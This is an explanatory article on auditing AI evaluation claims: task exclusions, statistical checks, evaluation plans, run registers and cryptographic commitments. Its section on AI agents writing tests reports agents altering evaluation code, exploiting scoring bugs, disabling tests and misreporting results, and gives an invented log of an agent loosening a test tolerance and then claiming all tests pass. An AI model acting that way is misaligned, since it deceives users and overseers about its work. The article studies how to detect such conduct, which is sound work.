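Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent on Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reads a task's instructions, tests and reference solution, then looks for faults in the instructions, the computing environment and the grading. It has to judge whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. The answer determines a severity score:

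- **0:** The task is clear and the grading is fair. Hard tasks belong here too if the difficulty lies in the work itself.
- **1 (minor):** An expert could work out what the tests want, but only with deliberate effort.
- **2 (major):** Essential information is missing or misleading, or the tests don't match the task.

The agent gave 25.7% of tasks a major flag and another 15.1% a minor one. Safety and medical benchmarks had the highest rates of major flags, at 42.2% and 41.5%. Deleting every task with a major flag would therefore remove the largest share of tasks from the benchmarks where a missing check could do the most harm, which is a strong argument for repairing those tasks instead.

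Reviewers examined 56 major flags and agreed fully with 73% of them and at least partly with 91%. In a second mode, the agent also reads records of models attempting the task. Reviewers agreed fully with 92% of 25 major flags from this mode on SWE-bench Verified, and at least partly with 96%. The agent missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed.

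Different audits can flag very different sets of items. Without the records, the agent gave major flags to only 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers found about 82 faulty tasks among just 138. So whether one audit flagged an item isn't enough to judge whether dropping it was right.

Wang and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks from five benchmarks that publish results for each task. The average model score rose on all five, including by about 13 percentage points on DABstep, a data analysis benchmark. Scores rose by several points even when they removed only the tasks with major flags. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised accuracy by an average of 7 to 10 points. Tests that reject correct solutions lower every model's score, so a rise after an exclusion is no evidence of bad faith. Deleting hard but fair tasks would also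 raise scores, so a rise doesn't show that the exclusion was justified either.

An agent that sees models fail a task may flag it for that reason. Wang and colleagues checked this by separating tasks that models passed from tasks they failed. On most benchmarks, the second mode flagged a share of passed tasks that was comparable to or higher than the first mode's. The flags therefore didn't simply track failures, though knowing about a failure could still have influenced some of them.

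The threshold for excluding tasks strongly affected rankings. Warp, a coding system, ranked 11th on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Removing every flagged task moved it up to 4th, while removing only tasks with major flags moved it down to 15th. Both rules are easy to defend, so someone who saw the results before choosing a rule could pick whichever suited them.

### Questions about the exclusion rule

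Four questions help to separate a sound exclusion from a convenient one:

1. **Did the evaluators fix the rule before they saw the results?** If they did, they couldn't have chosen between two reasonable thresholds according to who gained.
2. **Did they apply it to every model?** If a developer drops faulty tasks for its own model and compares the result with rivals' scores on the full set, the comparison is unfair even if every dropped task was faulty.
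3. **Did they judge each item without knowing which models had failed it?** Reviewers who look only at one model's failures will mostly find faults that hurt that model.
4. **Did they publish the scores both with and without the dropped items?** Readers can then see how much the decision mattered and reject it if they disagree.

The last question is the most useful in practice because outsiders can check the answer immediately. A "yes" also limits the damage from a "no" to the others. Publishing both scores takes almost no extra work if the evaluator has only deleted items, since it already has all the results. If it has repaired items, it has to rerun them on every model.

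Developers can reasonably object to applying the first question too strictly, because nobody can write a rule in advance for a fault that nobody has noticed. Many faults come to light only when a strong model fails an item it should have passed. Careful preparation doesn't prevent this. OpenAI had three experts review each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark still contained dozens of faulty tasks. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

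A developer that knowingly keeps a faulty task also publishes a misleading score. A sensible compromise is to set the exclusion procedure in advance instead of the list of items. For example, the developer could commit to dropping any task in which two reviewers, without access to the results, independently find a correct solution that the tests reject. This allows for unexpected faults but prevents the developer from choosing items by their effect on its score.

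### Testing the excluded items

If results for individual items are available, a checker can test whether an exclusion favoured a particular model. Suppose Model A fails 125 of 500 tasks and its developer drops 25 tasks, 12 of which A failed. If the developer had picked the 25 at random, we would expect A to have failed a quarter of them, or 6.25.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability of a result at least this extreme. There are $\binom{125}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ tasks that A failed and $\binom{375}{25-k}$ ways to choose the rest from those it passed, so

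$$P(X \geq 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{25} \frac{\binom{125}{k}\binom{375}{25-k}}{\binom{500}{25}} \approx 0.009$$

Excluding tasks at random would almost never favour A this much. But honest exclusions aren't random either, because maintainers drop faulty tasks, which models fail more often. The low probability therefore shows only that the dropped tasks were unusually hard for A.

The results of other models help to explain why. Suppose Model B failed 120 of the 500 tasks and we consider two possibilities for the dropped 25:

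| | All 500 tasks | After the exclusion, if B failed 12 of the 25 | After the exclusion, if B failed 5 of the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75.0% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Model B | 76.0% | 77.3% | 75.8% |

If B and the other models also failed about twice as many of these tasks as expected, the tasks are hard or faulty, and someone has to read them to find out which. If B failed only 5, close to the 6 expected, the exclusion favours A and reverses the ranking.

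We can also test the two models together. Suppose that A alone failed 50 of the 500 tasks and B alone failed 45, while among the 25 dropped tasks, A alone failed 9 and B alone failed 2. The exclusion removed seven more tasks that only A failed than tasks that only B failed. If we draw 25 of the 500 tasks at random thousands of times, a difference of seven or more in A's favor occurs in only about 0.2% of draws. Tasks that both models failed don't affect the difference, so general difficulty is less likely to distort the result.

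*BenchMarker* (2026) uses a similar control for multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers ranked ten models on the full benchmarks, on the questions left after removing flawed ones, and on a random selection of the same size. Removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than randomly removing the same number did. A checker can repeat the random selection many times to see how much movement to expect by chance.

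Even if only A did badly on the dropped tasks, the exclusion may have been justified. If the tests require a function name that the instructions never mention, a rival model that memorised the original fix will pass while an equally able model fails. The most direct check is therefore to have reviewers read the 25 dropped tasks mixed with 25 retained ones of similar difficulty, without telling them which were dropped or which models failed them. If the reviewers find faults in 20 of the dropped tasks and 3 of the retained ones, the exclusion was mostly sound.

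For tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer usually wants a low score, so exclusions are suspicious when they remove tasks its model passed. A checker should look for an unusually high pass rate among the dropped items. The developer can also benefit from keeping a broken test, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

### Testing many exclusions

A probability of 0.009 is less impressive if the checker found it after testing many exclusions. If a checker tests 50 unrelated exclusions, all of them random, there is a 36% chance that at least one will give a result this small. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold falls to 0.001, and A would have to fail at least 14 of the 25 dropped tasks to reach it, but in the example it failed only 12.

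Testing ten models on the same exclusion raises the same problem, but less severely, because models tend to fail the same tasks. This overlap makes the correction stricter than necessary. No correction is needed if the checker had a reason to examine this exclusion and this model before seeing the data. A checker who tested the pattern only after noticing it should treat the result as a lead, and test the same developer's next exclusion before drawing a conclusion.

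The reverse mistake is to treat a large probability as proof of fairness. If a developer drops three tasks, all of which its model failed, the probability is still 0.015, so an exclusion this small can't fall below a strict threshold even when it is completely one-sided.

### Effect and intent

Even when an exclusion clearly put Model A ahead of Model B, item-level results don't distinguish between several possible causes. A's developer may have selected tasks to improve A's score. Or its engineers may have investigated A's failures, excluded in good faith the tasks where the benchmark was at fault, and never thought to check the tasks that only B had failed. Both explanations would produce the same pattern of results.

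Evidence of intent has to show what the developer knew when it decided on the exclusion. Useful signs include two thresholds tried on the same results and a stated reason that doesn't fit the tasks. Records of when someone wrote the exclusion rule are stronger evidence. A refusal to explain is weak evidence, since companies have many reasons not to answer questions.

When only the effect is established, the auditor's wording should stay with it. "Favoured" describes what an exclusion did, while "cherry-picked" and "manipulated" make a claim about motive. Suppose reviewers found faults in 9 of the 25 dropped tasks, of which A had failed 6 and B had failed 4. The finding could then read:

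The developer excluded 25 of 500 tasks. This raised Model A's score from 75.0% to 76.2% and lowered Model B's from 76.0% to 75.8%, which put Model A ahead. Reviewers who did not know the results found faults in 9 of the excluded tasks. With only those 9 removed, Model B leads 76.4% to 75.8%. The developer has not explained the other 16 exclusions, and we do not know why it made them.

With this wording, the developer gets credit for the justified exclusions and readers know which ranking to use. The developer also has a specific question to answer about 16 named tasks, which is easier to resolve than an accusation of dishonesty.

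## Auditing with access to plans, runs and logs

Outsiders usually can't determine why a developer excluded 16 tasks, but an auditor often can by checking the developer's records of what it planned, what it ran and when it changed the criteria.

### Starting from the plan

Suppose a developer planned to apply 40 criteria and published results for 37. An auditor who starts from the report and traces each published score back to its run could confirm all 37 and never learn about the other three criteria, because no published score leads to them. An auditor who starts from the plan and follows each of the 40 criteria forward will find that three are missing from the report.

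Financial auditors also work in both directions. They trace an entry in the accounts back to an invoice to check that the sale happened, and trace a shipping record forward to the accounts to check that nobody left a sale out.

Researchers who document their own work usually do so to let readers trace reported claims back to the evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering AI agents, comes with a ledger that readers can use to trace every numeric claim to a file and line. The ledger has no entries for results that aren't in the paper.

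*Kepler* (2026) describes a system for playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where the score depends on how many actions an agent takes. Its developers recalculated the action counts for 363 completed levels from an append-only log, whose existing entries software can't change. The counts matched exactly on 354 levels, and none of the nine discrepancies inflated the score. This is good evidence that the agents didn't tamper with their counts. It doesn't show whether the people running the system repeated bad runs or selected good ones. The developers cover those practices in a separate policy.

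An audit still needs some backward checks. Only they can reveal a fabricated score or a criterion that someone added after seeing the results, like the undeclared outcomes that COMPare found in clinical trials.

### Records to request

Five records cover most of the ways that criteria can narrow:

- **The evaluation plan**, with every revision and its date. This supplies the baseline criteria.
- **A register of all runs**, including those that crashed or that someone stopped early. A run with no published result may be an omission.
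- **The grader instructions and their version history.** These should include the rubric, the weights, any caps, the judge's prompt and model version, and the code that calculates the score.
- **The exclusion log**, which should say who dropped each item, when and why, and whether they had already seen the results.
- **Item-level results**, with each answer and the grader's decision on it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), supports part of this list. It recommends disclosing the judge's prompt and model version, or the rubric given to human graders. At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the model tested, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. None of these disclosures would reveal a test that the evaluator planned or ran but didn't report, so an auditor has to ask for the plan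 and the register separately.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that logs include the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the submitted answer. It also warns that an agent's instructions may be split between the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw.

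The register is the hardest record to verify, because a developer that wants to hide a run can leave it out. The auditor should compare it with records that the evaluation team doesn't control, such as bills for computing time or the model server's logs. If the server handled 40 batches of test questions and the register lists 36, the developer has to explain the other four.

### The audit step by step

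1. Identify the version of the plan that was in force when the first run began. If the developer revised it later, record what changed and which results were already available.
2. Give every planned criterion a number and follow it through the register, the grader instructions, the item-level results and the report. Note where each trail stops or changes.
3. Compare the register with outside records to look for missing runs.
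4. Compare the grader instructions used in each run with the planned ones. Paired probes can show whether a change in wording affected the grading.
5. Recalculate the published scores from the item-level results and check the denominators.
6. Match every missing item to an entry in the exclusion log, then test whether the exclusions favoured a particular model.
7. Trace the published scores back to their runs, to find altered numbers and undeclared additions.
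8. Rerun the evaluation on the baseline criteria.

Where a trail stops often shows what kind of change occurred. These are four invented criteria from one plan:

| Planned criterion | Run | Grading | Report | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on when to seek emergency care | Completed | As planned | No result | The developer had a result and left it out |
| Resistance to misleading documents | None | None | No result | The developer didn't run the test |
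| Treatment of contrary evidence | Completed | Reworded after the first run | Score under the original name | The criterion changed after results were available |
| Coding tasks | Completed on 500 | As planned | Score on 477, with a footnote | The developer disclosed the exclusion |

An auditor can distinguish the first two rows, but an outsider who read only the report couldn't. The difference between the rows matters because the developer of the emergency-care test knew the result when it published the report.

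The rerun often takes little work. If the developer stored the model's answers, the auditor only has to grade them again. For a test the developer never ran, the auditor needs the model itself, in the same version and with the same settings.

The auditor should first grade the stored answers under the developer's own criteria, to check that the published score can be reproduced. Suppose the developer published 74.0%, and the auditor gets 73.5% with the developer's criteria and 69.0% with the baseline criteria. The estimated effect of the narrowing is then 4.5 points. Comparing the baseline result with the published score would give 5.0, but half a point of that came from judge noise or some other difference between the developer's grading and the auditor's.

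Baseline criteria can also be wrong. In a case study of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found that task errors and ambiguities had caused the benchmark to understate agents' performance by nearly 50% on a measure of consistency over five attempts. An auditor who accepts that some items are faulty should report the rerun's results with and without those items.

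### How many criteria to check

If an auditor can't check every criterion, it should choose a random sample. With $N$ planned criteria, of which the developer dropped $k$, a sample of $n$ contains at least one dropped criterion with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If the developer dropped 3 of 40 criteria and the auditor checks 10, this is

$$1 - \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{40 \times 39 \times 38} \approx 0.59$$

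The chance depends heavily on how many criteria are missing:

| Criteria checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding an omission if 3 are missing | If 1 is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |
| 25 | 95% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

Finding nothing in a sample of 20 is therefore only mild reassurance. If the developer had dropped four criteria, the auditor would miss all of them about 5% of the time. These figures are correct only if the auditor recognises every omission in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one of the three omissions in a sample of 10 falls from 59% to about 50%.

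The auditor should check every criterion when a single omission could change a decision, as in a test for dangerous capabilities, and should switch to a full check as soon as a sample reveals one unexplained omission. Checking whether each criterion in a 40-row plan reached the report takes so little time that sampling is rarely justified. Sampling makes more sense for slow or expensive steps, such as reading long logs or paying experts to regrade answers.

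Sampling is least useful for long rubrics. If someone deleted 3 of ResearcherBench's 931 criteria, an auditor who checked 20 at random would find a deletion only 6% of the time, and would need to check nearly 600 for a 95% chance of finding one. If the auditor has both versions of the rubric, a file-comparison program can check all 931 immediately.

The auditor should draw the sample of criteria after the developer has handed over the records. A developer that knew the sample in advance could tidy up the records for those criteria and leave the rest incomplete.

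### Audits of public material

Audits of developers' claims done without private records suggest how much an outsider can verify. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and assessed whether the information released with each claim was enough to check it. Only 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and missing access to the evaluation's context. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few for a precise estimate across the industry.

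Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit with a more lenient standard, rated 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 HELM reports. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different scales, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found that most claims lacked strong public support.

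STREAM is a detailed reporting standard for chemical and biological risks. Developers who follow it state, among other things, how many items a test has, how they created the grading criteria and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts rated the report independently and then settled disagreements as a group. They also sent the ratings to the companies for comment.

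At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria for at least one test, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would prove a conclusion wrong. Within a single document, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another.

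These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so typical ones were probably worse. But the developers published all three before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it. The results describe reporting in early 2025 and may not apply to current models.

One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, shows how a small change of format can hide a difference between models. It asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so its report showed no improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which a model has to select every correct answer. When SecureBio later ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

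This wasn't a silent narrowing, because OpenAI stated which format it had used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But Reed and colleagues argue that developers should explain how such choices could affect the results. They note that OpenAI did this clearly for another test, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

A report could also meet every STREAM criterion and still omit a planned test, since the standard applies mainly to the tests a developer chose to include. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same gap. It proposes a short reporting format for whatever evaluations a developer has run, and deliberately doesn't require completeness. Such formats make published tests easier to understand, but an auditor still needs the plan to find the missing ones.

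### When AI agents write or run the tests

AI agents now write many of the tests for their own code and run some evaluations from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents modified evaluation code to report success regardless of their performance, and others in which agents exploited scoring bugs. In ordinary coding work, agents have also disabled failing tests without permission.

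*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) searched the logs of 300 AI research runs for 14 kinds of research misconduct and found 3,964 apparent violations, with at least one in 299 of the runs. Exaggerated contributions and misleading reports of the work made up 57.6% of the violations. In the 120 runs where agents had to improve a score, 48.3% involved exploiting the test cases or gaming the evaluator.

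These figures don't measure how often agents narrow criteria. Most of the violations were of other kinds, and Siow and colleagues deliberately left the hidden test files where agents could open them, but told the agents not to use them. On 60 logs annotated by experts, 87.1% of the detector's findings were correct, and it found 83.3% of the violations. If the same precision applied to the 300 runs, about 500 of the findings would be wrong. Siow and colleagues also cite earlier work by Luo and colleagues (2025), which found AI research systems using only part of a dataset without documenting it. That is much closer to silent narrowing.

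Commit histories and run logs can reveal these changes. A commit is a saved set of edits in version-control software such as Git, with a date, an author and the exact lines that changed. Suppose the records of a coding task contain this sequence:

- 14:02: A test fails because the program returns 4.7 and the expected answer is 4.2.
- 14:05: The agent raises the test's allowed error from 0.01 to 1.
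- 14:06: The test passes.
- 14:08: The agent tells the user that all tests pass.

The order of events looks suspicious, even though the final code and the agent's message both look fine. An auditor can confirm the problem by running the original test on the final code, because the test will still fail.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, includes instructions for a similar audit. The auditor compares the grading files in the agent's workspace with the originals and treats any modification as a critical violation. The auditor also looks for a smaller test set, a filter that removes hard samples, or a different split between training and test data. Other checks cover whether the agent reported only some random seeds (the starting values that make repeated runs differ) or replaced an average score with the maximum.

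An agent sometimes has good reason to change a test. If a user asks for prices in euros instead of dollars, the old test should fail and the agent should update it. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, distinguishes adapting a test from weakening it. An edit most clearly weakens a test when it removes checks, accepts a strictly larger set of outputs or hides something the agent broke. An edit that replaces one expected value with another that is equally strict is harder to judge, because the agent may just have misunderstood the task. About five of the judgments in *FrogNano* were borderline.

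Running the old and new tests on deliberately broken programs can help with unclear cases, just as paired probes help with rubrics. If the old tests catch 18 of 20 planted bugs and the new ones catch 11, the agent has weakened the tests, whatever its reason for editing them.

The auditor should compare the numbers of tests found, run and skipped across runs, as well as the number that failed. A log showing "480 passed" looks like a success unless the auditor knows that an earlier run had 500 tests.

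An agent that can edit its tests may also be able to edit the records. Git lets users rewrite history and choose a commit's date, so the auditor should prefer copies of the records kept on a server the agent can't modify. Moving files out of an agent's workspace may not stop the agent from reading them. *Kepler* describes an agent that read all 2,172 lines of a game's source code and then scored a perfect 100. The developers moved the game files out of the agents' workspaces, but agents could still reach them elsewhere on the machine, so the developers also scan the logs for access to those files.

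Language models can help auditors read long logs, particularly if they search separately for what the first pass missed. In Siow and colleagues' system, one model reads the log in segments and a second checks its findings. When the second model also searched the whole log for further violations, the share of violations found rose from 38.9% to 83.3%, while precision fell only from 93.2% to 87.1%. A weaker second model found far fewer, so an auditor should test the system on logs with known violations before relying on it when it finds none.

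Agents don't always weaken tests when they have the chance. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of proposed code changes in which 42.9% of those made with agents included tests, compared with 40.0% of those written by people alone. Changes made with agents more often added tests, while people working alone more often modified or deleted existing ones. An edited or deleted test is therefore weak evidence of misconduct by itself.

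Good protection can also make tampering rare or ineffective. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of 280 coding tasks, reports trying 20 deliberate cheats, including renaming and editing the tests, and all of them scored 0. A later scan of 26,355 agent runs with 14 families of detectors, followed by judging of a sample, confirmed no case in which an agent had defeated the grader. These checks could have missed some, and the paper acknowledges that no benchmark of this kind can stop a program from recognising particular inputs and treating them differently.

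### Safeguards that leave evidence

A developer can make a later audit much easier by publicly fixing its criteria before it has any results. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, did this for a benchmark in which models predict how changes would affect a company. One aim was to check whether the models' ranking on simulated banks matched their ranking on real organisational changes. They fixed the test plan, including five criteria for agreement, on 29 October 2026, the day before the benchmark runs began. One criterion required a correlation of at least 0.6 between the two rankings, and the result was 0.92.

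On 2 November, after the benchmark results were available, they added a sixth criterion, a correlation of at least 0.4 after removing any real changes that a model had recognised. The result was 0.83. A dagger marks this criterion in the results table, and a note explains that they specified it later. They also label a comparison with a public leaderboard as unplanned. Because both are labelled, a reader can easily discount them.

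The dagger doesn't cover every departure from the plan, however. Siddiqui and Perera also settled the final set of 33 real changes on 2 November, and the five original criteria depend on that set too. They disclose this in the text, but a reader who looked only at the table could think the rest of the test was exactly as planned. An auditor should therefore check when the evaluators finalized the data as well as the thresholds.

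Siddiqui and Perera also recorded a SHA-256 hash of their software, scoring rules and other benchmark files before running the models. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret plan and reveal the plan to an auditor later. If the auditor calculates the same hash, the developer hasn't changed the plan.

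This method has some weaknesses:

- The developer could publish the hashes of ten different plans and later reveal whichever suits its results. A public register should show how many plans it committed to.
- The date has to come from someone else, because a developer can put any date on its own file.
- Someone could guess a short or predictable plan and confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.
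- A hash is useful only to someone who can get the file. Siddiqui and Perera keep their scoring code and simulated banks private, so the public can see the hashes but can't compare them with the files.

A matching hash shows that a file stayed the same, but not that anyone used it. Cryptographic proofs can fill part of this gap. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The developer runs a model on public test items and publishes the score with a proof. Anyone can then verify that one fixed set of private weights produced that score.

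South and colleagues demonstrated the method on several real models, and the computing it required varied between them. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the wider field, reviewing work from 2017 to 2025 on proofs for training, testing and running models.

Such a proof covers only the items that went into it. A developer that runs 480 items of a 500-item test can produce a valid proof for those 480, so the reader has to compare the items in the proof with the full test. If an LLM judge graded the answers, the proof would also have to cover the judge and its instructions. Otherwise, the developer could narrow the criteria during grading.

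Another approach uses secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer that can sign a statement about the software they ran. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes how an auditor could obtain a certificate of the evaluated system from a group of enclaves and store the certificate in a public registry. A customer could later check that the system answering their questions was the same one. This is a proposal for future work, and it relies on trust in the hardware and its manufacturer.

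These methods are more useful for finding omissions when combined. A developer could publish the hash of a numbered list of 40 criteria, state that there are 40, and commit to releasing a certified result for each. If only 37 results appeared, anyone could see that three were missing, even if the criteria were secret.

But none of these safeguards can show that the plan was adequate. If a developer never planned to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, it could register the plan, hash it, run every test in it and prove every score, and readers would still learn nothing about that risk. Someone with relevant expertise has to compare the plan with the dangers the evaluation is supposed to cover.

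*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) warns that verifiability can undermine accountability. This could happen, for example, if developers favour tests whose results are easy to prove, or if readers treat a proven score as evidence of safety in general. An auditor can reduce that risk by stating beside each verified result which baseline criteria it doesn't cover.

### Who can see the records

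Most of these records are private, sometimes for good reasons, such as keeping test questions out of training data or withholding hazardous details. ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need full details to fix problems. If a dataset is too dangerous to share, ISED recommends explaining how its creators built and validated it.

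A right to see the records has to come from a law, a contract or a commitment by the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can request documentation from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. These arrangements serve the regulator, so a customer or independent researcher can't use them to demand a developer's run register.

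What an auditor is allowed to see matters as much as who the auditor is. An evaluator with full access to a model can run any missing test, but can't tell whether the developer already ran it and withheld the result. An evaluator who receives only the final safety report is in much the same position as an outsider. To find silent omissions, the auditor needs the dated plan and the complete register, and preferably permission to publish its findings.

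If the developer refuses to provide a record, the auditor should name that record in the conclusion and explain what they couldn't check without it. For example, an auditor who didn't receive the register could write that all 37 published scores matched their runs, that three planned criteria had no published result, and that they couldn't determine whether the developer had tested those three.
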